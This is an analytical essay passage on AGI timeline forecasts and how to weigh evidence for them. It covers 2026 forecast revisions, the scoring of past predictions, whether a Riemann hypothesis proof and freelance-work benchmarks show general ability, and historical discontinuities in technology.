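| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April revision brought the dates forward by about a year and a half. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes this mainly to faster growth in the time horizons that METR measures. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months, so around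 a third of his revision may have come from his impression of one model and the rest from measurements.

By August the group had found other ways to estimate the date. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working unaided. An Automated Coder would correspond to making them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings. At five months per doubling, the simple method gives May 2028. The full model, which also used time horizons and company revenue, moved Kokotajlo's date about six months earlier, to the November 2027 shown in the table.

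The three methods gave similar answers, which made the group somewhat more confident. But all three use figures from the same companies in the same boom. The starting speed is also uncertain. A METR experiment found gains of 4 to 20 percent, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic employees reported an average fourfold gain.

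The November revision was the largest. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. Lifland moved his median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

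A good forecaster's next revision should be about as likely to go later as earlier. A forecaster who can predict that new evidence will bring the date forward should have moved it already. Three moves in one direction prove little by themselves, and the group had pushed its dates back during 2025. Still, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought many people revising in November were catching up with evidence they should have used months before. He also thought some had now gone too far, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Lifland and colleagues, whose various methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, admit that they published quickly and that their modelling may contain errors.

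### Legg and Christiano in November 2026

Other experts changed their forecast dates that month. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some thought superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) could arrive as early as 2027.

Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 from 50 to 65 percent. Inc. Russia links the change to a run of scientific results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude on 20 November. The change is much smaller than the AI Futures Project's, but Legg's estimate had barely changed before. According to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, he first published a forecast of even odds by 2028 at the end of 2011, because he expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially for decades. If minimal AGI does arrive by then,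 his 2011 forecast will have been one of the best in the field.

Legg's test for AGI, as The Decoder describes it, requires a system to pass a broad set of ordinary cognitive tasks. Human teams with full access to the system then spend months looking for a weakness, and the system passes only if they find none. If a system that met his definition appeared in late 2027, people might not know until 2028.

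Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent one of the main techniques for training chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, forecasts a much more extreme milestone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that he sees a 1 in 3 chance, if nobody slows development, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The takeover forecast depends on security and human decisions as well as on what AI is able to do. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

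The two forecasts appear compatible, since AI could reach minimal AGI without going further, but they imply different speeds. Legg has predicted that full AGI will come several years after minimal AGI. Christiano gives a substantial chance that AI will pass both points, and go well beyond them, within the year. He reasons that AI may speed up AI research as it has already sped up mathematics.

### Scoring recent forecasts

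Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked forecasts against about 18 months of results. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Only AI company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have given good forecasts.

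Todd began with his own published expectations and the forecasts he made as a member of LEAP in August 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, he predicted that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most other panel members had expected less. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

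The largest error was in pure mathematics. In the December 2024 researcher survey, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each, was about 2054. Todd counts OpenAI's solution of one of the seven in September 2026 as meeting that description, about 28 years before the median date. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, followed in November.

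Todd suggests two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated exponential growth as linear, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent seemed equivalent to a rise from 10 to 12 percent instead of from 10 to 20 percent.

His method is informal. He chose which forecasts to check and graded himself, and some of the statements he graded were never meant as precise predictions. By his count, he made five formal forecasts, of which three fell within his stated range and two were much too slow. Most of the results also depend on the same fact, that AI improved faster than its earlier trend, so they are fewer independent tests than they seem.

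A more serious problem with Todd's ranking by accuracy is that it closely matches a ranking by optimism. Portfolio reports that in LEAP the public expected less progress than experts in 71 percent of forecasts, and that the median expert expected far less than the heads of the leading laboratories. When progress is unexpectedly fast, the most optimistic group will look most accurate whether or not it has any skill. The same exercise in 1967 would have ranked Simon last because his forecasts were too optimistic.

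Company leaders have also made forecasts that were wrong even allowing for Todd's rule of thumb. In 2020 Elon Musk said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in under five years, and in 2024 he said it would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Neither forecast came true on time. Leaders can also have motives other than accuracy. According to Tom's Guide, Demis Hassabis acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

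Other checks found forecasts less pessimistic than Todd did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median predictions for several benchmarks with the scores at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, the median prediction was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. On a test of simple computer use, the median was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent, and on a cybersecurity test the median was 20 points too low. The errors again lean towards underestimation, but the nearly exact median on FrontierMath, one of Todd's own examples, does not fit the claim that "almost everyone underestimated it". After ChatGPT arrived, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 researcher survey and judged the experts' forecasts "just right" overall. Researchers who were about right on milestones a few years away later missed by decades on mathematics,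 so accurate short-range forecasts do not guarantee accurate longer-range ones.

### What benchmark accuracy says about AGI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters cannot measure their reliability on AGI because no AGI forecasts have resolved. Their accuracy in forecasting benchmarks and revenue is only a partial guide to their accuracy in forecasting AGI.

Forecasters can be too pessimistic about one measure of AI progress and too optimistic about another. In a Metaculus tournament that paid prizes for accuracy, participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Similarly, Todd expected progress on mathematics tests to take years longer than it did, but he and most other forecasters correctly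 predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Revenue is harder to inflate than a test score, since customers have to find a product useful enough to pay for. But it doesn't always reflect ability. In an interview, Dwarkesh Patel and Christiano discussed why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled in speed.

To turn a benchmark trend into a date for AGI, a forecaster must also decide which score would amount to AGI, and the accuracy of past forecasts gives little help with that decision. Lifland and colleagues concede that they do not know what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In August 2026, with the same data and model, Kokotajlo was 90 percent confident of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland was 90 percent confident of one only by October 2070. Even if next year's benchmark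 scores matched both men's expectations exactly, most of that forty-year difference could remain.

The record is more useful for ruling forecasts out than for showing which one is right. The researchers who expected no Millennium-level proof until about 2054 also expected machines that could do every task by 2042. Those dates are inconsistent, since a machine that could do every task could also produce the proof, and AI has already reached the milestone they expected in 2054. Their 2042 date therefore deserves less weight. But that doesn't make 2027 right, and the people who now predict 2027 have yet to be tested on anything as broad as AGI. Jessica Taylor's collection of old forecasts, *2025 in AI predictions*, includes her own 2023 prediction that AI would still fail at certain word puzzles that people find easy. She later marked it false and said she had underestimated language models,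 particularly reasoning models. Her error shows that one supposed barrier was weaker than she thought, but not how many others remain.

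## What success on a narrow task shows about general intelligence

Shane Legg's higher estimate for AGI in November 2026 followed a run of scientific results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People drew similar conclusions from Deep Blue and AlphaGo, although each program could only play its game. Critics have called this kind of reasoning a mistake since the 1960s. Their arguments fit Deep Blue very well but today's language models less well, because a single model can write a proof, repair a program and control a robot. The arguments still help explain where these models fail.

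### The case against the inference

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus on the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" with AI at the far end, so that every improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey got a few metres closer, but it could never have reached the moon by climbing better.

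Mitchell, a computer scientist, also denies that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. She notes that journalists and companies have often described new systems, from Deep Blue to Watson to GPT-3 (an early OpenAI language model), as steps towards general AI. If she is right, a system can be the best in the world at its task without bringing general AI any closer. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the main obstacle is common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, causes and other people that humans use without noticing.

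How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has had about a billion years to improve how animals see and move, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) quotes his conclusion that abstract thought is not especially difficult in itself and only seems so to humans, who have not yet mastered it.

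Moravec's point also applies to games. DeepMind's researchers described Go, which very few adults ever become strong at, as one of the most challenging domains for AI. Gary Marcus, whom Mitchell cites, answered that charades, which children play, would be much harder for a machine, because players have to act, use language and work out what other people are thinking.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, distinguishes doing a task well (performance) from the wider understanding we would expect of a person who did it well (competence). Chess programs on a laptop outrank every human player, but they could not explain why a type of move is good, and could teach a beginner only by playing against them. Brooks's other example is an algorithm that correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy.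 It could only roughly locate the baby in the picture, and could have mislabelled a collage of baby body parts as a baby.

People make this mistake because the same reasoning works well on other people. Brooks later wrote that we judge from how a person performs one task how well they would do at others (cited in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Someone who can describe a photograph of a baby can almost certainly also point to the baby, but we can't assume the same of a machine.

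The names of tests encourage the same error. Mitchell cites one benchmark, the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset. When machines beat the human scores on tests like it, CNN ran the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". But machines can find statistical shortcuts to the right answers on many of these tests, so a high score did not mean that a machine could read a contract or a novel as a person would.

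These arguments show that success at one task does not by itself imply general ability, but they leave open whether it can be evidence of general ability. The monkey comparison is persuasive because everyone knows that trees do not reach the moon, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how far a particular AI method can go.

### How language models differ from Deep Blue

Deep Blue searched through possible moves and replies, then scored the resulting positions with rules written for chess, which were useless for a task like translating a letter. Brooks adds that by the 1970s computers were fast enough for this approach to beat programs that imitated human players' reasoning, so most researchers abandoned the imitation. Chess programs succeeded without anyone having to learn how people think about the game.

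The same trained language model produces a proof, a working program or an election forecast, depending on the user's request. Language models' scores on different tests also tend to rise together, a pattern the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lists results for Anthropic's newest model on ten benchmarks, covering skills as different as fixing software, reading charts, searching the web and controlling a robot. That model beat Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, on all ten.

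However, scores can rise together without one ability helping another. A school that hires better teachers in every subject will see its history and physics marks rise in the same year, even though the physics lessons don't teach history. AI companies can likewise collect training material for programming, vision and robotics at the same time. They also choose which benchmarks to publish. Rival companies' models also rank differently from test to test. On the nine benchmarks with scores for both, Opus 5.5 beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on six and lost on three, including scientific research, so a single general ability cannot explain all of the results.

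Better evidence of transfer comes from tasks that developers did not train a model to do. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 had become much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained on. It used robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. On a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9 percent, compared with 39.4 percent for Opus 5.5, and it outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots.

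A model known for mathematics and programming also improved at seeing and moving, which weakens both Moravec's paradox and Brooks's argument. It doesn't refute them, because the training data may have included similar tasks, and because a one-year-old copes with rooms, objects and people that nobody has arranged for a test.

### When critics reclassify a success

Supporters of AI complain that critics stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it, a pattern researchers call the AI effect. People once regarded chess as a test of the intellect, but after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, many called it mere calculation. Anyone who reclassifies every success this way cannot count any success as evidence of progress toward AGI, even when AGI is close.

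But it can also be reasonable to change one's mind about a task after a machine succeeds at it. Deep Blue showed that excellent chess was possible without general intelligence, which nobody could be sure of before, so it made sense to value chess less as a test. Moravec had also written nine years before the match that such games were comparatively easy for computers, so he was not making an excuse after the event.

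De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can understand, share and learn from, and that the AI results on the Riemann hypothesis provide none of this. Computer checks establish that the theorem is true, so the objection concerns what mathematicians gain from the proof. The objection is a serious one about the purpose of mathematics, but it has little bearing on what AI can do, because a machine that finds correct proofs nobody understands is at least as capable as one that finds only proofs people can follow.

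### Weighing a success with Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule, a basic result in probability theory, can turn this dispute into one about numbers. It gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, based on its probability beforehand and on how likely the evidence was if the hypothesis was true and if it was false. Let "near" mean that AGI will arrive within, say, ten years, and "far" that it will not. Then:

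P(near, given the success) = P(near) × P(success if near) ÷ [P(near) × P(success if near) + P(far) × P(success if far)]

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AGI is near, and a machine then succeeds at a famous task. Suppose also that this success had a 90 percent chance of happening if AGI is near and a 50 percent chance if it is far. Out of 100 possible worlds, AGI is near in 20, and the machine succeeds in 18 of those. It also succeeds in 40 of the 80 worlds where AGI is far. AGI is near in 18 of the 58 worlds where the machine succeeds, so the probability that AGI is near rises from 20 to 31 percent.

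If the success instead had a probability of 0.85 with AGI far, almost as high as with AGI near, it would happen in 18 near worlds and 68 far ones. AGI would then be near in only 21 percent of the worlds where the success happens (18 out of 86). The difference is summarised by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

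| Chance of success if AGI is near | Chance of success if AGI is far | Likelihood ratio | Chance AGI is near after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 31% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 21% | 14% |

The formula does not include how impressive the success was. Dreyfus, Moravec and Brooks in effect argue that successes like Deep Blue's were nearly as likely if AGI was far away as if it was near, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. Someone who takes such a success as a sign that AGI is near thinks it would have been much less likely if AGI were far away.

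The last column can be used to check whether a critic is reclassifying successes unfairly. In the first row, success has a 58 percent chance, and the probabilities of AGI after a success and after a failure, weighted by the chance of each, average to the original 20 percent. To be consistent, a person who would have lowered the probability of AGI after a failure must therefore be willing to raise it after a success. In the second row, almost everyone expected the machine to succeed, so its success barely changes the probability of AGI, but a failure would have been informative.

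Several proofs from the same model are not independent evidence that AGI is near, because once a model has produced one hard proof, more are likely whether AGI is near or far. Treating five proofs as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, would raise a 20 percent probability of near-term AGI to 83 percent, which overstates the evidence.

### What makes a success informative

A success is strong evidence that AGI is near when it would have been surprising in a world where AGI is far off. This depends heavily on how general the method is. Engineers can build a machine for one specific task without a general method, so successes like Deep Blue's are common whether AGI is near or far off. DeepMind's AlphaZero was somewhat more informative because it used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But it had to be trained separately for each game, and each trained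 program could play only that game. A model that does many unrelated tasks without retraining is stronger evidence still.

A success is weaker evidence of general intelligence when it depends on task-specific engineering, and outsiders often cannot tell how much of the result to credit to the model. Experts may have broken the problem into steps, supplied hints or discarded hundreds of failed attempts. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reviewed published tests of AI on long, realistic tasks and found that almost every one lacked something essential, such as a record of human interventions, public logs or an account of the cost.

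The strength of the evidence also depends on whether someone named the task in advance. Suppose AGI is far off and there are 20 famous unsolved tasks, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being solved by AI in a given year. The chance that AI solves at least one that year is 88 percent. A commentator who waits for a success and then calls that task the crucial test is reporting something that was very likely even with AGI far off. A forecaster who picked the task beforehand and explained what success would mean has much better evidence.

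### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers, in 1859. A prime is divisible only by itself and 1. Individual primes seem to appear at random, but mathematicians can predict how common they are on average. The hypothesis implies that the distribution of primes never strays too far from that prediction. Hundreds of other results depended on it being true.

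The proof that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. By the day after its release, several checking programs had confirmed it. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the checks also showed that the code stated the hypothesis correctly and did not exploit a loophole in the software.

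Yates expects people to remember this as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult mental activity. He compares it to Move 37, which astonished professional players in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Moravec would have questioned the word "difficult". If abstract thought only seems hard because humans are bad at it, then overtaking humans at mathematics may be an earlier stage of AI progress than it appears.

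Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes two readings of the proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, sees it as a warning. He wrote that this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as an early sign of dangerously advanced AI, and compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of 15 percent enriched uranium. Bombs usually use more highly enriched uranium, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 15 percent.

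On the other reading, the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. AI could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. One plausible reason is that Lean can check whether a proof is correct, so a model can make many attempts and its developers can train it on the ones that succeed. No program can check a wedding plan this way, because its success depends on the guests, the weather and the couple's families.

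The proof is good evidence of a general method, since Claude can also write code, translate and do office work. It is weaker evidence of what Claude can do without expert help, because Alpöge, a professional mathematician, worked with it. The result does not show what Claude could have done for someone who knew no number theory.

The claim that people named the proof in advance is only partly convincing. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing hardware. The story names the problem, but as an example of a harmless request with a terrible result, which did not require Bostrom to believe that only a dangerous AI could find the proof. Events also happened in a different order from the story, since the proof came from a system that had not taken over anything. A stricter prediction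 would have listed the other abilities expected to appear at about the same time.

The proof surprised forecasters. Superforecasters had given only a 10 percent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of this one might come in 2050. But a surprising event is not always strong evidence that AGI is near. Suppose someone thought there was a 20 percent chance that AGI was near and accepted the superforecasters' 10 percent for the proof. They might have reached that 10 percent by giving the proof a 30 percent chance if AGI was near and a 5 percent chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then 6, and the proof raises their chance that AGI is near to 60 percent. But they could also have reached 10 percent with chances of 14 percent and 9 percent, in which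 case the proof raises it only to 28 percent.

The smaller revision seems more reasonable for anyone who had followed the news. OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium problems, in September, and released 706 significant results at once in October. By November, AI had clearly become extremely good at mathematics, and one more proof mainly confirmed this. Someone who had ignored AI since 2024 should revise further, but on the basis of all these results together.

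Mathematicians may learn more from reading the proof. Tao said in March that they prize such problems partly because a solution seems to need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two fields. If Alpöge's proof contains such an idea, that would count against the view that the model only searches faster than people do. The proof was too long and rough for anyone to judge this in the first days. Mathematicians were also studying a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that proof is also correct, human methods were already close to a solution in 2026, and Claude's success was a smaller advance over them.

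### Whether the ability carries over to paid work

If skill at mathematics comes from a general ability, the same models should be getting better at ordinary work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent, a model that can use software and carry out many steps without supervision, received the client's brief and files. Three people compared its work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

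In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Evaluators judged about 46 percent of the agents' submissions poor in quality and 36 percent incomplete, and one video ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best score by mid-2026, at 15.8 percent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new best of 41.3 percent. The best result therefore rose from 6 of the 240 projects to about 99 in thirteen months.

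Success on these projects is stronger evidence of general ability than any single proof. The projects have little in common, the organisers keep nearly all of them secret, and a model cannot pass by finding an answer that a program accepts. Mazeika and colleagues contrast AI with the electronic calculator, which put human calculators out of work but could not do their next jobs. They argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, and not merely fitted to the test, would probably have many of the general skills needed for new jobs.

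Some of the rise came from giving agents more resources. For its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave them up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it improved. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to clients or working in a team, so even a score of 100 percent would not amount to AGI. The model scored 41.3 percent, which means it still failed on most projects.

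The models' performance is uneven, as it is on other tests. Forecasts based on time horizons assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the index did not fall as human working time rose. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled professional does quickly.

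Jaggedness also explains why people disagree about what to call these systems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in thezvi that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". Mowshowitz himself thought it would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Both can be right, because a large gain on very hard tasks makes no difference to someone who wants help with an email.

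### Whether the gap with open-ended work is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the most developed argument that recent successes do not transfer. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless researchers and regulators find better ways to run them. Two of the three made a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

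They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers gave an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers about AI. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

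The agents did all the engineering without help, but both reviewers clearly rejected the papers, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budget. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

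The table compares this experiment with the Riemann proof and the freelance projects. In these cases, AI has done worse on tasks that define success less exactly.

| Work | What the AI had to start from | How others judged the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | A precise statement and a mathematician's guidance | Software checked every step | Proved, November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | People compared it with a professional's work | 41.3% of projects accepted, November 2026 |
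| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | Researchers who had studied the same question reviewed it | Both papers rejected, August 2026 |

The comparison is evidence of a gap, but both the models and the tasks differ. On the Remote Labor Index, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent of projects, a fifth of the share Fable 5.2 completed later in the year. The research test also covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and have published the reviews so that other experts can judge.

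It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test whose answers a computer can check, the best score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent in September 2026. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance projects, rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent. The difference between the scores widened from about 38 points to 53, but the ratio between them fell from 16 to about 2.3. Neither comparison shows whether the gap is growing, because a point on one test is not equivalent to a point on the other, and freelance projects with a clear brief are less open-ended than research. Kirgis and colleagues measured research ability only once, but they plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, which would show whether performance on open-ended research is also improving.

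## How often science and technology have advanced in sudden jumps

Scientific progress is rarely linear, as people who expect AGI to arrive suddenly often point out. But this is weak evidence for a sudden arrival, because steady exponential growth is nonlinear too. History supports the idea only if technologies have often advanced far beyond their past trends. People often take two well-known accounts of scientific and technical change to show that this has happened, and AI Impacts has tried to count the cases.

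### Revolutions and S-curves

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", using a shared paradigm (a set of theories, methods and model solutions) to solve the puzzles it raises. He called results that do not fit the paradigm anomalies. Scientists eventually explain most anomalies or set them aside, but if serious ones accumulate, the field enters a crisis. A new paradigm may then replace the old one in a revolution, as Einstein's physics replaced Newton's.

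*Jolting Technologies* (2025), a paper on acceleration in AI, cites Kuhn to support the view that technology does not always develop continuously, but Kuhn described changes in how scientists think, which need not produce a jump in anything measurable. When Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the planetary system in 1543, his model predicted the planets' positions hardly any better than Ptolemy's ancient one. The large gains in accuracy came decades later, with Tycho Brahe's observations and Kepler's elliptical orbits. A revolution can also end a trend by making the old measure pointless. Once chemists stopped believing in phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from burning things, they had no reason to estimate how much of it a material contained.

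The S-curve describes how a technology's measured performance levels off as it nears its limit. By then, a successor may already be improving along its own S-curve. The forecaster Nuño Sempere found this pattern in the record time for travelling round the world, one of the cases in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. Ships became faster throughout the nineteenth century, aircraft overtook them, and Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft overtook aircraft in 1961. Nobody could have predicted rockets by extending the trend in ship speeds.

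A series of S-curves can still add up to a smooth trend. If each technology improves tenfold before it stalls, and a successor always takes over then, the best available performance rises tenfold with each generation. Over many generations, this looks like steady exponential growth. The cost of computation fell in roughly this way as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors.

When a new technology overtakes an old one, the shape of the graph depends on how good the new one is when it takes the record. If it starts out worse and improves gradually, it matches the old technology before passing it, so the line bends but does not jump. If something prevents it from competing until it is already much better, the record jumps, as it did in 1919 when aircraft became able to cross the Atlantic nonstop. If no successor is ready, progress stalls. S-curves are therefore compatible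 with steady progress, jumps and stalls, and finding out how common each has been requires historical data.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) is a detailed attempt to collect such data. The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. According to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they asked for ideas on Facebook and Quora, offered a cash bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises.

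For each case, the researchers looked for a metric with usable historical data. Progress in cotton gins, machines that remove the seeds from cotton, could be measured in pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, or several other ways. The researchers ignored measures that nobody cares about. They have not finished examining about fifty of the suggestions.

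The researchers then estimated how fast the metric had been improving before each new data point. They treated almost every trend as either linear or exponential, and used their judgement about how far back to look. If a metric had been flat until 1967 and steep afterwards, they might calculate the rate for a 1992 data point using only data from 1967 onwards. After two jumps in a row, they generally assumed that a new, faster trend had begun.

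They could then convert each advance into years. In AI Impacts' own example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but it took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95

Because the formula subtracts the time that actually passed, catching up does not count as a jump. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once, the result is zero. The result also depends on whether the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential. A rise of 2 units a year from 600 is initially growth of a third of 1 percent a year. If growth compounded at that rate, the metric would have needed about 86 years to reach 800, and the discontinuity would be 81 years instead of 95. The difference is small here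 but very large in some of the historical cases.

AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". A researcher then judged whether each one was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. If the past data are sparse or erratic, a point far from the best-fitting line is not very surprising.

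### The ten largest clear jumps

The investigation covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust, and 14 were both. Ten events produced those 14, since one event can move several metrics. The table gives the size of the jump for each event, as AI Impacts calculated it.

| Event | Date | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
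|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | About 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German cannon | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
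| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

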